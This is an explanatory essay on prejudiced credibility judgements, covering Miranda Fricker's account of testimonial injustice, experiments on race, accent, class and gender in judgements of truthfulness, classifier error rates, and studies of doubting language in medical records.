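# Prejudiced credibility judgements and how machine learning reproduces them

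## What a credibility judgement is and how prejudice distorts it

A credibility judgement is a listener's estimate of how likely a speaker is to be right, based on how competent and sincere the speaker appears. Listeners use it to decide how far to believe what they are told. Who the speaker is also affects the estimate, and prejudice about race, class or gender can lower it. Doctors, police officers and caseworkers record their judgements in files, and computer models trained on those files can learn the prejudice.

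The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how prejudice distorts people's credibility judgements. Its main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Maycomb County, Alabama, in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young black man, is on trial for raping Mayella Ewell, a white girl whose family's house he passes on his way to work. Robinson's lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat Mayella led with the left fist, but a machinery accident disabled Robinson's left arm when he was a boy. Mayella had in fact tried to kiss Robinson, and he ran away.

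If Robinson tells the court about the kiss, the all-white jury will hear a black man insulting a white girl, but leaving it out makes a guilty verdict even more likely. The prosecutor, Mr Gilmer, asks why he ran if his conscience was clear, and why he used to do odd jobs for Mayella without pay. Robinson answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. This ruins his defence, because in Maycomb a black man who pities a white woman implies he is better off than she is. The jury convicts him, and he dies at the prison fence before any appeal.

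In Fricker's reading, the jurors really believe the defendant is guilty, and take a truthful man for a liar despite the evidence in front of them. She does not think they are cynics who know he is innocent and convict him anyway. She points to the end of Finch's closing speech, where he drops his voice and says something that his son hears as "In the name of God, believe him." Finch would have little reason to say that to people who already believed his client and lacked only the courage to acquit him.

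### Competence and sincerity

A statement can be false because the speaker is lying or because she is honestly mistaken. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, therefore defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if she is both sincere and competent. She is sincere if she believes what she is saying, and competent if the statement would be true were she to assert it sincerely. Anyone who knows that both conditions hold can infer from her saying it that it is true. The definition covers one statement on one occasion, so a notorious liar may still be trustworthy when he warns a stranger about a fire.

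Listeners judge sincerity and the risk of honest error in different ways. Elizabeth Fricker thinks that insincerity often shows in tone and manner, and that listeners watch for it without noticing that they do. She argues from common sense about people, but how well listeners detect lies remains a question for experiment. Honest error is harder to spot. Someone who misremembers a face may look and sound just like someone who remembers it correctly, so the listener needs to know something about the speaker, such as how good her eyesight is or how close she was standing. The listener may know such things about a friend, but she usually does not know them about a stranger and cannot look into them before asking a passer-by the time.

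Listeners rely on generalisations about kinds of people to judge whether a speaker is credible. Miranda Fricker calls these generalisations stereotypes, using the word neutrally for any widely held association between a social group and an attribute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of a family doctor. Patients who have never checked her degree take her word about a rash, because doctors as a group tend to know about rashes. Even careful listeners cannot avoid judging this way because, as McWilliams summarises the point in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, a hearer who does not know the speaker well must rely on social generalisations to judge on the spot.

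Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, borrows a related idea from the philosopher Edward Craig. A good informant must be likely to be right and open about what she knows, and she must also have some outward mark that lets other people recognise this. Fricker's example is a lookout up a tree, because anyone on the ground can tell that she can see for miles. The lookout's height is a good mark, but listeners also use poor ones, such as skin colour and accent.

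### Deficit, excess and prejudice

Miranda Fricker argues that listeners have a duty to match their belief in a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, though she grants that there is no precise science for doing this. A speaker who is believed less than the evidence warrants has a credibility deficit, and one who is believed more has a credibility excess. Deficits mostly hurt the speaker and excesses mostly help, but there are occasional exceptions. The television detective Columbo benefits from a deficit, because suspects take him for a bumbler and are caught off guard. An excess may burden an overworked family doctor whose patients trust him on questions only a specialist could answer.

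Many credibility deficits have nothing to do with prejudice. Fricker imagines a moral philosopher who looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so discounts what he says about a dispute in her field. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department, so she has underrated him through an ordinary mistake about his job.

Identity prejudice is a negative belief or attitude about people of a social group that resists evidence and affects how a member of the group is judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the resistance matters with a character named Solomon, who grows up in a small rural community that teaches him women are poor at abstract thought. He meets nothing there to contradict this, so his belief is false but not yet held despite contrary evidence. Then he goes to university and studies beside very able women. If he still believes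 it, his evidence no longer explains why, and Fricker's account attributes the belief to some ill feeling toward the group. The attitude doesn't have to be a belief. A woman who sincerely believes in equality of the sexes may still take female political candidates less seriously.

Testimonial injustice is Fricker's term for the wrong a speaker suffers when a listener's identity prejudice produces a credibility deficit. She calls Robinson's case systematic because he faces racial prejudice in every part of his life, including the courtroom. She contrasts it with the case of philosophers of science at a conference full of research scientists, who consider them out of touch and discount what they say. The scientists' disdain is limited to that setting.

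Other philosophers dispute whether the wrong requires a prejudiced individual. Fricker named the phenomenon, but others had described it earlier. McWilliams points to Sojourner Truth, who complained in 1867 that men could not bear a woman to say anything about a man.

### Accent and "female intuition"

A speaker's class often affects her credibility through her accent. Listeners can infer from it something about where she comes from and how much schooling she has had, and Fricker observes that it also changes how much they believe her, especially when they meet her only once. Fricker imagines a boy from a ruling elite who benefits from this. His school gives him a distinctive accent and a confident air, and nearly everyone then treats him as an authority.

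Fricker extended the account to poverty in *Miranda Fricker*, a conversation with Garrau and Lavergne (2023). People commonly assume that the poor make bad decisions about food, for instance by not buying fresh vegetables. But someone who has no working fridge and whose shifts change from week to week may be right that the vegetables would go to waste. An outsider who knows nothing of that life can easily mistake this explanation for an excuse.

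Fricker's example of gender prejudice comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who was to marry him, suspects that Tom Ripley has killed him. She is right, and her evidence is that Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, replies: "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He treats her evidence as a feeling. He doubts Marge's competence, whereas the Maycomb jury doubted Robinson's honesty.

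Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, notes that Greenleaf regards Marge warmly and desperately needs information about his son. Both should have made him listen to her. Fricker allows that he may not know he is using her sex to silence her, and that he may mean it kindly, but he still misses the truth about the murder.

Both stories are extreme. Fricker thinks that in ordinary life prejudice will seldom make a listener reject something obvious or believe something absurd, because people generally have an interest in getting things right. It tends to shift belief a little, without anyone noticing, and this matters when the shift is enough to change whether the listener accepts the claim.

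Real listeners don't calculate credibility, but invented numbers can show how prejudice affects it. Suppose a listener accepts a claim when she thinks it at least 75% likely to be true. She thinks a speaker is 90% likely to be sincere and, if sincere, 90% likely to be right. Leaving aside liars who are right by accident, she considers his claim 81% likely to be true, so she believes him. If prejudice lowers her estimate of his competence from 90% to 80%, the likelihood falls to 72% and she does not believe him. Had both estimates started at 98%, the same ten-point cut to his competence would have lowered the likelihood from 96% to 86%, and she would still have believed him. The same prejudice may therefore make a listener reject one speaker's claim but only reduce her confidence in another's.

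### A model that predicts whether a complaint is false

Machine-learning systems do use explicit numbers and an explicit cut-off. Take a model that predicts whether a complaint to a public agency is false. Its training data is a collection of old complaints. Each complaint has features, the recorded facts that the model may use, such as the wording or the complainant's postcode. Each also has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, which is either "false" or "genuine". Google's *Supervised Learning*, a page for beginners, describes a dataset as a collection of such examples. During training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels reasonably well. The agency then runs the model on new, unlabelled complaints.

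A label records only what somebody wrote down. An investigator who disbelieved a truthful complainant may have written "false", and a model trained on that label cannot detect the error. The label "false" also covers both lies and honest mistakes, which are different kinds of failure. A feature may also act as a proxy, or stand-in, for something that nobody recorded, as a postcode can for race or class.

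A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Many classifiers first give each case a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as belonging to the category. In the spam example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, an email with a score of 0.51 goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 and to the inbox if the threshold is 0.95. Scores are calibrated when they match how often cases turn out to belong to the category. If a classifier scores complaints on how likely they are to be false, about 30% of those with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be false, both overall and in each group of complainants.

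The classifier can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a truthful complaint that the model flags as false, and a false negative is a false complaint that it lets through. ("Positive" refers to whatever the model is looking for, so here it is bad news for the complainant.) Suppose that 10,000 complaints come in and that 500 of them really are false. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing to be detected is present, is then 5%. The results might look like this:

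| | Really false | Really truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as false | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of false complaints that the model misses, 100 out of 500, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of truthful complaints that it flags, 950 out of 9,500, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged complaints that are false, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged complaints are truthful. Precision is low despite the seemingly acceptable error rates because the base rate of false complaints is low. A tenth of the truthful complaints is more than twice the number of false ones the model catches. With the same two error rates and a base rate of 50%, precision would be 89%.

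Accuracy, which Google defines as the proportion of all classifications that were correct, hides this. It is 89.5% in the example, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 95%.

If the agency raised the threshold, the model would probably flag fewer false complaints and fewer truthful ones, as Google explains. Suppose it then flagged 250 false complaints and 190 truthful ones. Precision would rise to 57%, but half of the false complaints would go unflagged. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the agency considers it worse to miss a false complaint or to flag a truthful one, and more training data can't determine that.

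Developers train a language model without labelling examples by hand. The model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and the word that actually follows serves as the answer. Such models can also produce text, and chatbots are built on them. Developers usually add alignment training, which is meant to make the model helpful and stop it from giving prejudiced or harmful answers. An official can paste a complaint into a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether it sounds true, even though the chatbot was not designed to sort complaints. The reply may then serve as a classification, although nobody has chosen a threshold for it.

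## What experiments show about race, gender, class and belief

A listener's judgement of a speaker starts with a cue, such as a face, a name, an accent or a way of dressing. The cue suggests what group the speaker belongs to, which brings a stereotype to mind. The stereotype affects how competent or sincere the speaker seems to the listener, and so whether she believes him. Psychologists study these steps by keeping a statement the same and changing the cue.

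Suppose a tenant phones a housing officer to report that the landlord has cut off the heating. The officer hears a working-class accent, thinks of people who exaggerate to get repairs done, and trusts the caller a little less. Before the call, she thought the heating was equally likely to be on or off. If she expects callers to be right eight times in ten, whether the heating is on or off, the call should leave her 80% sure that it is off. If the accent lowers her expectation to six in ten, she will be only 60% sure.

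A second tenant checks his own radiator and phones with the same complaint. Each report multiplies the odds that the complaint is true by the chance that the caller would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false. This ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, for a caller she credits at 0.8, and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for one she credits at 0.6. If she starts from even odds, two reports bring her to 16 to 1 in the first case and 2.25 to 1 in the second.

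| Agreeing reports | Belief if she credits each caller at 0.8 | Belief if she credits each caller at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 94% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% |

If the officer sends an inspector only when she is at least 70% sure, one caller from the group she trusts is enough, but two from the group she discounts are not. If the landlord, whom she credits at 0.8, then denies the story, her belief drops to 36%, even though two witnesses contradict one. Had she credited everyone at 0.8, it would be 80%. These figures hold only if the callers are independent. If the second tenant is only repeating what the first told him, his call adds nothing, and an officer who thinks neighbours stick together may discount him for that reason too.

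Experiments on the early steps have mostly used faces. Lloyd and Hugenberg describe two in *Beyond bias*. In the first, 22 White participants recognised anger faster on Black faces than on White ones, and happiness faster on White faces. In the second, 24 White participants watched faces change expression and marked the moment when anger appeared or vanished. Their scores on the Implicit Association Test, which infers what people associate with a group from how quickly they sort words and pictures, predicted when they saw anger in Black faces but not in White ones. Both samples were tiny, but a later study of trainee teachers found a similar pattern. The trainees more often misread Black children as angry, and those who did so most also tended to see the children's misbehaviour as hostile.

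People can hold a stereotype about their own group. Lloyd, Hugenberg and their colleagues asked 126 Black and 150 White Americans how much emotional pain someone would feel after an event such as a grandparent's death. Both groups expected Black people to feel less pain than White people.

### Race and judgements of lying

In *Black and White Lies* (2017), Lloyd, Hugenberg and three colleagues found that White participants called Black speakers truthful more often than they did White speakers, the opposite of what the findings above might suggest. They ran six studies with 605 participants, most of whom watched videos of Black and White college students describing people they knew. Each student appeared twice, once telling the truth and once lying.

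The Black students in the videos might have been more convincing, so the researchers played 68 White participants the same recordings and presented either a Black or a White person as the speaker. Participants still chose "truth" more often when they thought the speaker was Black. The effect was stronger among White participants who said on a questionnaire that they wanted to respond without prejudice.

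The last study tracked the eye movements of 58 White participants, who had a "truth" box and a "lie" box on the screen below each video. They again clicked "truth" more often for Black speakers, but they also looked at the "lie" box sooner for them. The researchers concluded that White participants feel an initial impulse to disbelieve a Black speaker and then overcorrect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *White People Show Race Bias When Judging Deception*, Lloyd adds that people outside the laboratory often judge while rushed, tired or distracted, and cannot correct themselves under those conditions.

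This is plausible, but looking at an answer early doesn't mean having judged it correct. Someone anxious not to call a Black speaker a liar might look at the "lie" box early because she is worried about choosing it. Black participants also tended to believe Black speakers, and their wish to respond without prejudice did not predict how strong this tendency was, so something besides correction must be at work in their case.

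The reversal also appears when adults judge children. Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy (2023), in *Adult’s veracity judgments of Black and White children’s statements*, recruited 593 American adults, half of them Black and half White. Each read two stories in which a teacher suspects a seven-year-old of cheating on a spelling test or damaging a laptop, and the child denies it. The researchers deliberately kept the evidence unclear. One story showed a picture of a Black child and the other a White child, and each child's name was chosen to match the picture.

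In a study by Zanette and colleagues, White participants called the White child a liar 51% of the time and the Black child 36% of the time. For Black participants, the figures were 56% and 35%. On a ten-point scale of deceptiveness, White children averaged 5.23 and Black children 4.16. Adults usually lean towards believing children, so the researchers regard the judgements of the Black children as typical and the suspicion of the White children as unusual.

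White participants who cared more, for their own reasons, about being unprejudiced were less likely to call the Black child a liar. Each extra point on the nine-point scale of this motivation cut the odds by about a quarter. The paper says "nearly half", but that figure seems to come from the wrong row of its results. Worry about what other people would think made no difference, perhaps because everyone answered anonymously online. Motives and the other factors in the analysis together explained only 5% of the variation in how people judged the Black children.

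Zanette and colleagues also describe a British study of mostly White adults who read a child's allegation of physical abuse. The participants voted to convict the accused in 79% of cases when the child was Black and 69% when the child was White. But on the Implicit Association Test, they associated honesty more with White children, and those who did so more strongly trusted the child's testimony less.

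Giving someone too much credibility can also harm them. Lloyd and Hugenberg cite research in which White evaluators rated weak essays more generously when they thought the author was Black. A student who gets praise for a weak essay doesn't learn how to improve it.

### Telling honest speakers from liars

A listener may believe two groups equally often and still be worse at spotting who is lying in one of them. Psychologists separate the two problems with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of lies that she calls lies, and F the share of truthful statements that she calls lies, which is the same thing as a classifier's false positive rate. The function z turns each share into a position on a normal curve. Her sensitivity, or ability to tell lies from truths, is

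d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and her response bias, here her general leaning towards the answer "truth", is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener hears equal numbers of lies and truths from each of two groups. She judges 50% of the first group's lies and 30% of its truths to be lies. For the second group, both figures are 40%. Overall, she judges 40% of each group's statements to be lies, and her response bias is almost the same for both (0.26 and 0.25). But her sensitivity is 0.52 for the first group and zero for the second, which means she cannot tell the second group's lies from its truths. An honest speaker from the second group has a 40% chance of being taken for a liar, compared with 30% for one from the first.

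Lloyd and Hugenberg report that White participants in several of the lie-detection studies were better at telling lies from truths when the speaker was White. In the one study with participants of both races, 123 Black and 118 White participants showed the same pattern. A listener who overcorrects by leaning further towards "truth" for Black speakers will believe more of the honest ones and more of the dishonest ones, but will be no better at telling them apart.

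The two authors blame unfamiliarity and lack of attention. In a related task, White participants were worse at distinguishing real from fake smiles on Black faces than on White faces, and they looked less at the eyes of Black faces. When researchers showed 121 participants only the eyes, the difference disappeared, which suggests that attention partly explains it.

The same weakness could lead to a patient getting the wrong treatment. In a set of studies, 976 White and 79 Black participants, some of them medical providers, had more trouble telling real pain from faked pain on Black faces than on White faces. In one study, 154 people looked at photographs of footballers who were either injured or pretending. They recommended more treatment for White players who were injured than for those who were faking. For Black players they recommended the same treatment in both cases, so some of it would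 go to players who didn't need it.

### Race in mock juries

In *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (2021), 822 volunteers eligible for jury service watched a realistic recording of an invented trial and deliberated in 144 groups. The researchers varied the race of the defendant and of an informant who testified. They expected jurors to convict more often when the informant was White, but the informant's race made no difference to the verdicts.

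The defendant's race did matter, again in the direction nobody had predicted. Before deliberation, jurors' odds of convicting were 1.54 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one. For the groups' final verdicts, the ratio was 2.91, which would correspond to convicting about 30% of Black defendants and 55% of White ones. Jurors also found the government's witnesses more credible when the defendant was White.

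Jurors might have been overcorrecting, and more so in front of each other. But the researchers suggest that juries may examine police evidence more closely when the defendant is Black, as a check on bias elsewhere in the system. The experiment cannot distinguish a juror who does this because she knows something about policing, and is therefore weighing evidence, from one who is afraid of looking prejudiced.

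Experiments on sexual-assault cases have produced less favourable results for Black complainants. The systematic review *Mock Jurors’ Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims* (2025) found only one study that varied race, which involved an assault by one male college athlete on another. When the accused was White, mock jurors thought that a Black victim should have been able to resist more than a White one, and held him partly responsible for not doing so. Jurors with more racist attitudes were also more likely to think that people exaggerate the harm such assaults do to men.

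### Foreign accents and the failed replications

A foreign accent might make a speaker less believable because listeners are prejudiced against foreigners, or because they find the speech hard to follow and mistake that difficulty for a sign that the claim is false. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to isolate the second cause. They recruited 30 native speakers of American English and dropped two who guessed the purpose. Participants first recorded trivia statements themselves, so they would understand that speakers were only reading what the experimenter gave them. They then listened to 45 statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and marked each on a 14-centimetre line from false to true.

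The average mark was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 cm for speakers with a heavy one. The gap between native and accented speakers was about a twentieth of the line. Since the speakers were only messengers, and participants could not identify their native languages, Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed the gap to the effort of listening. If they are right, a speaker can suffer a credibility deficit even when the listener has no identity prejudice.

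In a second experiment, 27 listeners were told in advance that difficulty in understanding speech might affect how much they believed it. The warning helped only when the accent was mild. Listeners rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones (7.52 and 7.47), but heavily accented statements still scored only 6.9.

In 2021 Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found a much larger effect with 220 British listeners and Polish-accented English. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) recalculated the averages from that study's data in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*. On a scale from 0 to 100, listeners' ratings averaged 38 for Polish-accented statements and 60 for British-accented ones. The 22-point gap shrank to 14 among listeners who had first heard some stories in Polish-accented English.

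Barlow and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same recordings and a preregistered plan. Their 216 listeners gave the statements average ratings between 53 and 55, whatever the accent and whatever they had heard beforehand. The replication failed, but the explanation based on effort may still be right. In a comprehension test, listeners in the original study who had not heard the Polish accent beforehand correctly typed out 36 of 60 words, while their counterparts in the replication typed out 50. If the newer listeners had little trouble understanding the accent, difficulty would not have made the statements seem less true to them.

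Barlow and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with stereotypes of Polish migrants. Those who agreed with more of the stereotypes gave lower ratings to all statements, including those in a British accent, so the stereotypes did not explain any distrust specific to Polish speakers.

Other studies have also failed to find that a foreign accent makes statements seem less true. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, report that Souza and Markman found no effect in English and that Stocker found none in Switzerland. They then tested 60 Italian listeners, using 20 native speakers and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries. Each listener heard only native or only foreign speakers, so that nobody would compare the two. Accent made no difference to how true the statements seemed, although a separate group of listeners rated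 the foreign speakers less favourably on personal traits. With only about 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one reported in 2010.

### Class and regional speech

Class has received less direct study than race. The closest evidence comes from *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak* (roughly "Lost in Pronunciation"), a master's thesis by Kuyucu (2025). Participants heard speakers whose accents differed in status and in closeness to the standard language, and rated each speaker's warmth, competence and truthfulness.

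Listeners judged speakers with non-standard accents to be less competent but more truthful. Kuyucu attributes the extra trust to warmth. *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026) reports the same result for 137 adults, apparently from the same experiment.

This fits the distinction between competence and sincerity. A listener may think a man with a rural accent is honest but not trust him to understand a contract. Whether the accent makes people less likely to believe him would then depend on which quality the claim calls for, and a single rating of truthfulness can't show that. Accent is also only one sign of class, and the experiment did not test how people judge someone whose clothes or address suggest poverty.

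### Women as experts

Earlier experiments on the gender of expert witnesses had mixed results. Some found that jurors preferred men, some found no difference, and several found that women had more influence in fields people think of as female, such as child custody, and less in fields such as the car industry. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three mock-jury studies in which 1,853 people read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. Two of the studies varied the expert's gender with a photograph and kept the words the same.

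Gender had no detectable effect on verdicts in either study. In the first, jurors rated women slightly higher than men on knowledge of the case (5.84 against 5.67 on a seven-point scale). They were also less satisfied with a man's explanation if he had only a bachelor's degree than if he had a doctorate, though a woman's degree made no difference. The second study, with 738 participants, did not clearly reproduce the effect of men's degrees.

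Jurors' satisfaction with the explanation predicted verdicts much better. The testimony supported a guilty verdict, and the odds of that verdict were 53% higher in one study and 44% higher in the other for each extra point on the seven-point satisfaction scale. This is a correlation, and jurors who already thought the defendant guilty may have liked the testimony more. When the researchers made the wording less clear, satisfaction fell but verdicts did not measurably change overall.

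In *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?*, the economists Sievertsen and Smith (2024) asked members of the public about topical issues and showed them the same opinions from either a male or a female professor at a leading American university. Participants moved towards the experts' views, slightly more when the expert was a woman. Their answers exactly matched a female expert's opinion about 1.1 percentage points more often than a male expert's. The difference disappeared when Sievertsen and Smith removed the credentials.

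Women with strong credentials therefore did at least as well as men in these recent experiments. But a court or a university had already vouched for them, so we can learn little from experiments with professors and DNA analysts about how people judge a woman like Marge Sherwood in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, who had good evidence but no title.

### From the laboratory to courts and clinics

Outcomes in real courts differ from many of these results. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 9,000 civil jury trials in Illinois, in which Black litigants lost more often than White ones and Black plaintiffs won smaller sums. Real cases also differ in their evidence, injuries and lawyers, so the gap does not measure disbelief. Still, it makes it hard to assume that the more favourable laboratory results reflect how juries treat Black speakers.

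Participants in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison or miss out on treatment because of their answers, but that alone may not matter much. *White Participants’ Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* (2025) cites earlier work that found no consistent differences between simulated and real trials. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* (2025) cites research in which student and community mock jurors hardly differed, and in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds during deliberation. In the simulated drug trial, though, the racial gap was wider after deliberation, so experiments without deliberation may still miss part of such a gap.

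The time and attention that participants have probably matter more. Someone who watches a Black speaker and then a White one in a quiet experiment may well guess that the study is about race, and can adjust her answer. A doctor at the end of a shift sees one patient at a time, with no direct comparison, and if correcting for prejudice takes effort, she'll do less of it.

Equal treatment in an experiment does not prove that the participants are unprejudiced, and neither does extra belief in Black speakers. But if researchers count disbelief as prejudice and extra belief as disguised prejudice, no result could contradict their theory. The correction theory therefore needs more specific predictions. It implies that the reversal should be largest among White participants who care most about being unprejudiced, and both the video studies and the stories about children support this. It also implies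 that the reversal should shrink or disappear when people must answer fast or while doing something else. Lloyd infers this from eye movements, and the direct test is to impose the time pressure and compare the answers. Researchers can also look at judgements that people made without expecting to be checked for bias, such as the doubts doctors express in medical notes.

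## How disbelief is written into records

A doctor who doubts a patient is more likely to write that the patient "claims" to have taken her tablets, or "insists" that the pain is still severe, than to write "I don't believe her". These words stay in the file even if the doubt passes within a minute. Another doctor can read them years later without having met the patient, and a developer can use them to train a model.

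Some of these wordings cast doubt on the patient's honesty. "Claims", "insists" and "adamant" hint that she may be lying, and "malingering" and "drug-seeking" come close to an accusation. "Poor historian" casts doubt on her competence. It means that the person giving the history of the illness, usually the patient, gives a muddled or unreliable account. Doctors can also put a patient's word in scare quotes, writing that she had a "reaction" to a drug. Or they can present her account as hearsay, writing "she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache". Linguists call verbs such as "says" evidentials, because they show where the writer's information came from. *Beyond Words*, a guide to teaching medical students about their notes, contrasts a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain".

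Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Bias in the Medical Records of Black Patients and Women*, read 600 notes to identify such wording, then used software to search for it in 9,251 more, all from one clinic. The odds that a note contained a scare quote were 1.48 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The odds ratio for words such as "claims" was 1.25, and notes on Black patients also used more evidentials. Notes on women differed from notes on men only in being more likely to contain scare quotes, with an odds ratio of 1.22.

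Verbs that present a patient's account as hearsay are common in hospital notes. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) searched 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals for 13 terms and found at least one in 71% of them. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of notes, and "claims" in 0.27%. The odds that a note contained any of the terms were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and the gap was similar for men and women. The use of words such as "a" and "the" did not differ by race, so doctors were not writing differently about Black patients in every respect.

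These verbs may not express doubt. Lee and colleagues would replace "She claims her last drink was 3 weeks ago" with "Her last drink was 3 weeks ago". But the doctor did not see the last drink, and the second version presents the patient's word as the doctor's own knowledge. Doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years, and Lee and colleagues accept that many do so out of habit. The verbs are therefore weak evidence of disbelief in any single note. But a habit should affect all patients alike, so the racial gap in the verbs' use is stronger evidence.

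### Thirteen million notes

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, used a narrower definition on a much larger scale. They analysed 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 adult patients between 2016 and 2023. The notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology at one five-hospital American health system. They left out scare quotes and hearsay verbs, which doctors often use without doubting anyone. They counted "claims", "insists", "adamant", "malingering", "secondary gain" (a hidden benefit from being ill) and "drug-seeking" or "narcotic-seeking" as signs of doubt about a patient's sincerity. To detect doubt about competence, they looked at how clinicians described the patient as a "historian" (a source of their own medical history).

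A plain word search would have made too many mistakes. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on what the patient says, but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. "Not a good historian" contains the words "good historian". The team therefore had at least two people label each of more than 10,000 excerpts with stigmatising terms, 2,337 of them with credibility terms, drawn from two health systems. The labellers' agreement score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

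The team used 70% of the excerpts to train a classifier based on Clinical BERT, a language model trained on medical text. They used another 20% to refine it and the last 10% to check it. It classified 92% of excerpts correctly. Its macro-F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of true cases found and give rare categories the same weight as common ones, ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 depending on the term. Beach and colleagues think the classifier's errors were probably similar for all racial groups, in which case the errors would make the real gaps look smaller, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for each group.

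Only 0.82% of notes contained language that undermined the patient's credibility, and 0.26% contained language that supported it. The table gives the odds of each kind of language relative to notes on White patients, adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, diagnoses of substance use disorder and severe mental illness, the clinician's role and the department.

| Language in the note | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
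|---|---|---|---|
| Any undermining language | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Doubt about sincerity | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Doubt about competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Supporting language ("good historian") | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The three figures of 0.95 and 0.99 are too close to 1 to count as differences. For Black patients, the gap is widest for competence, which better fits a stereotype of people who cannot explain themselves than one of people who lie. Hispanic patients' sincerity was questioned less often than White patients', but their competence was questioned more often. Beach and colleagues suspect that language barriers explain the doubts about competence. They also suggest that doctors call Asian patients "good historians" because the doctors expected them to give worse accounts.

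Terms for drug-seeking were less common in notes on Black patients than in notes on everyone else, though every other doubting term was more common. Nobody asked the clinicians about this, but Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know the stereotype of Black patients as drug-seeking and avoid the words. That would resemble the overcorrection that Lloyd and Hugenberg proposed for judgements of lying.

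A ratio of 1.29 makes little difference in any one note. Undermining language appeared in about 7.2 of every 1,000 notes on White patients, so the ratio would mean about 9.3 in 1,000 for otherwise similar Black patients. But people with chronic illnesses accumulate many notes. If notes were independent, a White patient with 50 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one such remark, and a Black patient a 37% chance. Real notes are not independent, since a doctor who reads "poor historian" may well repeat it.

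Estimates of how common the language is also depend on what researchers count. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched admission notes for a list of stigmatising terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and found them in 1 of 40 notes. Beach and colleagues call their own 0.82% the tip of an iceberg. They may be right, but the 71% that Lee and colleagues found includes so much routine phrasing that we can't use it to estimate how much more stigmatising language there is.

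### Whether the doubt was warranted

None of these researchers checked whether the patients were telling the truth, so a patient who "insists she took her medication" may or may not have taken it. Beach and colleagues acknowledge that doubt is sometimes reasonable, for instance when a patient misremembers. They infer bias from the pattern across the whole collection of records and do not accuse any individual clinician of it.

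That inference assumes that, after adjustment, Black and White patients give doctors equally good reasons for doubt. The assumption could fail even if both groups are equally honest. Beach and colleagues point out that a doctor who communicates badly with Black patients may get a confused history and blame the patient for it. Their study adjusted for the department but not for the hospital or the individual clinician, so the gap would also look wider if doctors who often write "claims" happened to work where more patients are Black. Lee and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a gap, though mostly in milder words.

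The adjustments could also hide some prejudice. A diagnosis of substance use disorder is a clinician's judgement. If prejudice makes doctors quicker to give it to Black patients, comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

A better test would compare the doubts with independent evidence. Researchers could find patients whose doctors questioned whether they were taking a drug, then check blood tests or pharmacy records. If this evidence supported the Black patients' accounts more often than the White patients', it would suggest that doctors had needed less reason to doubt the Black patients.

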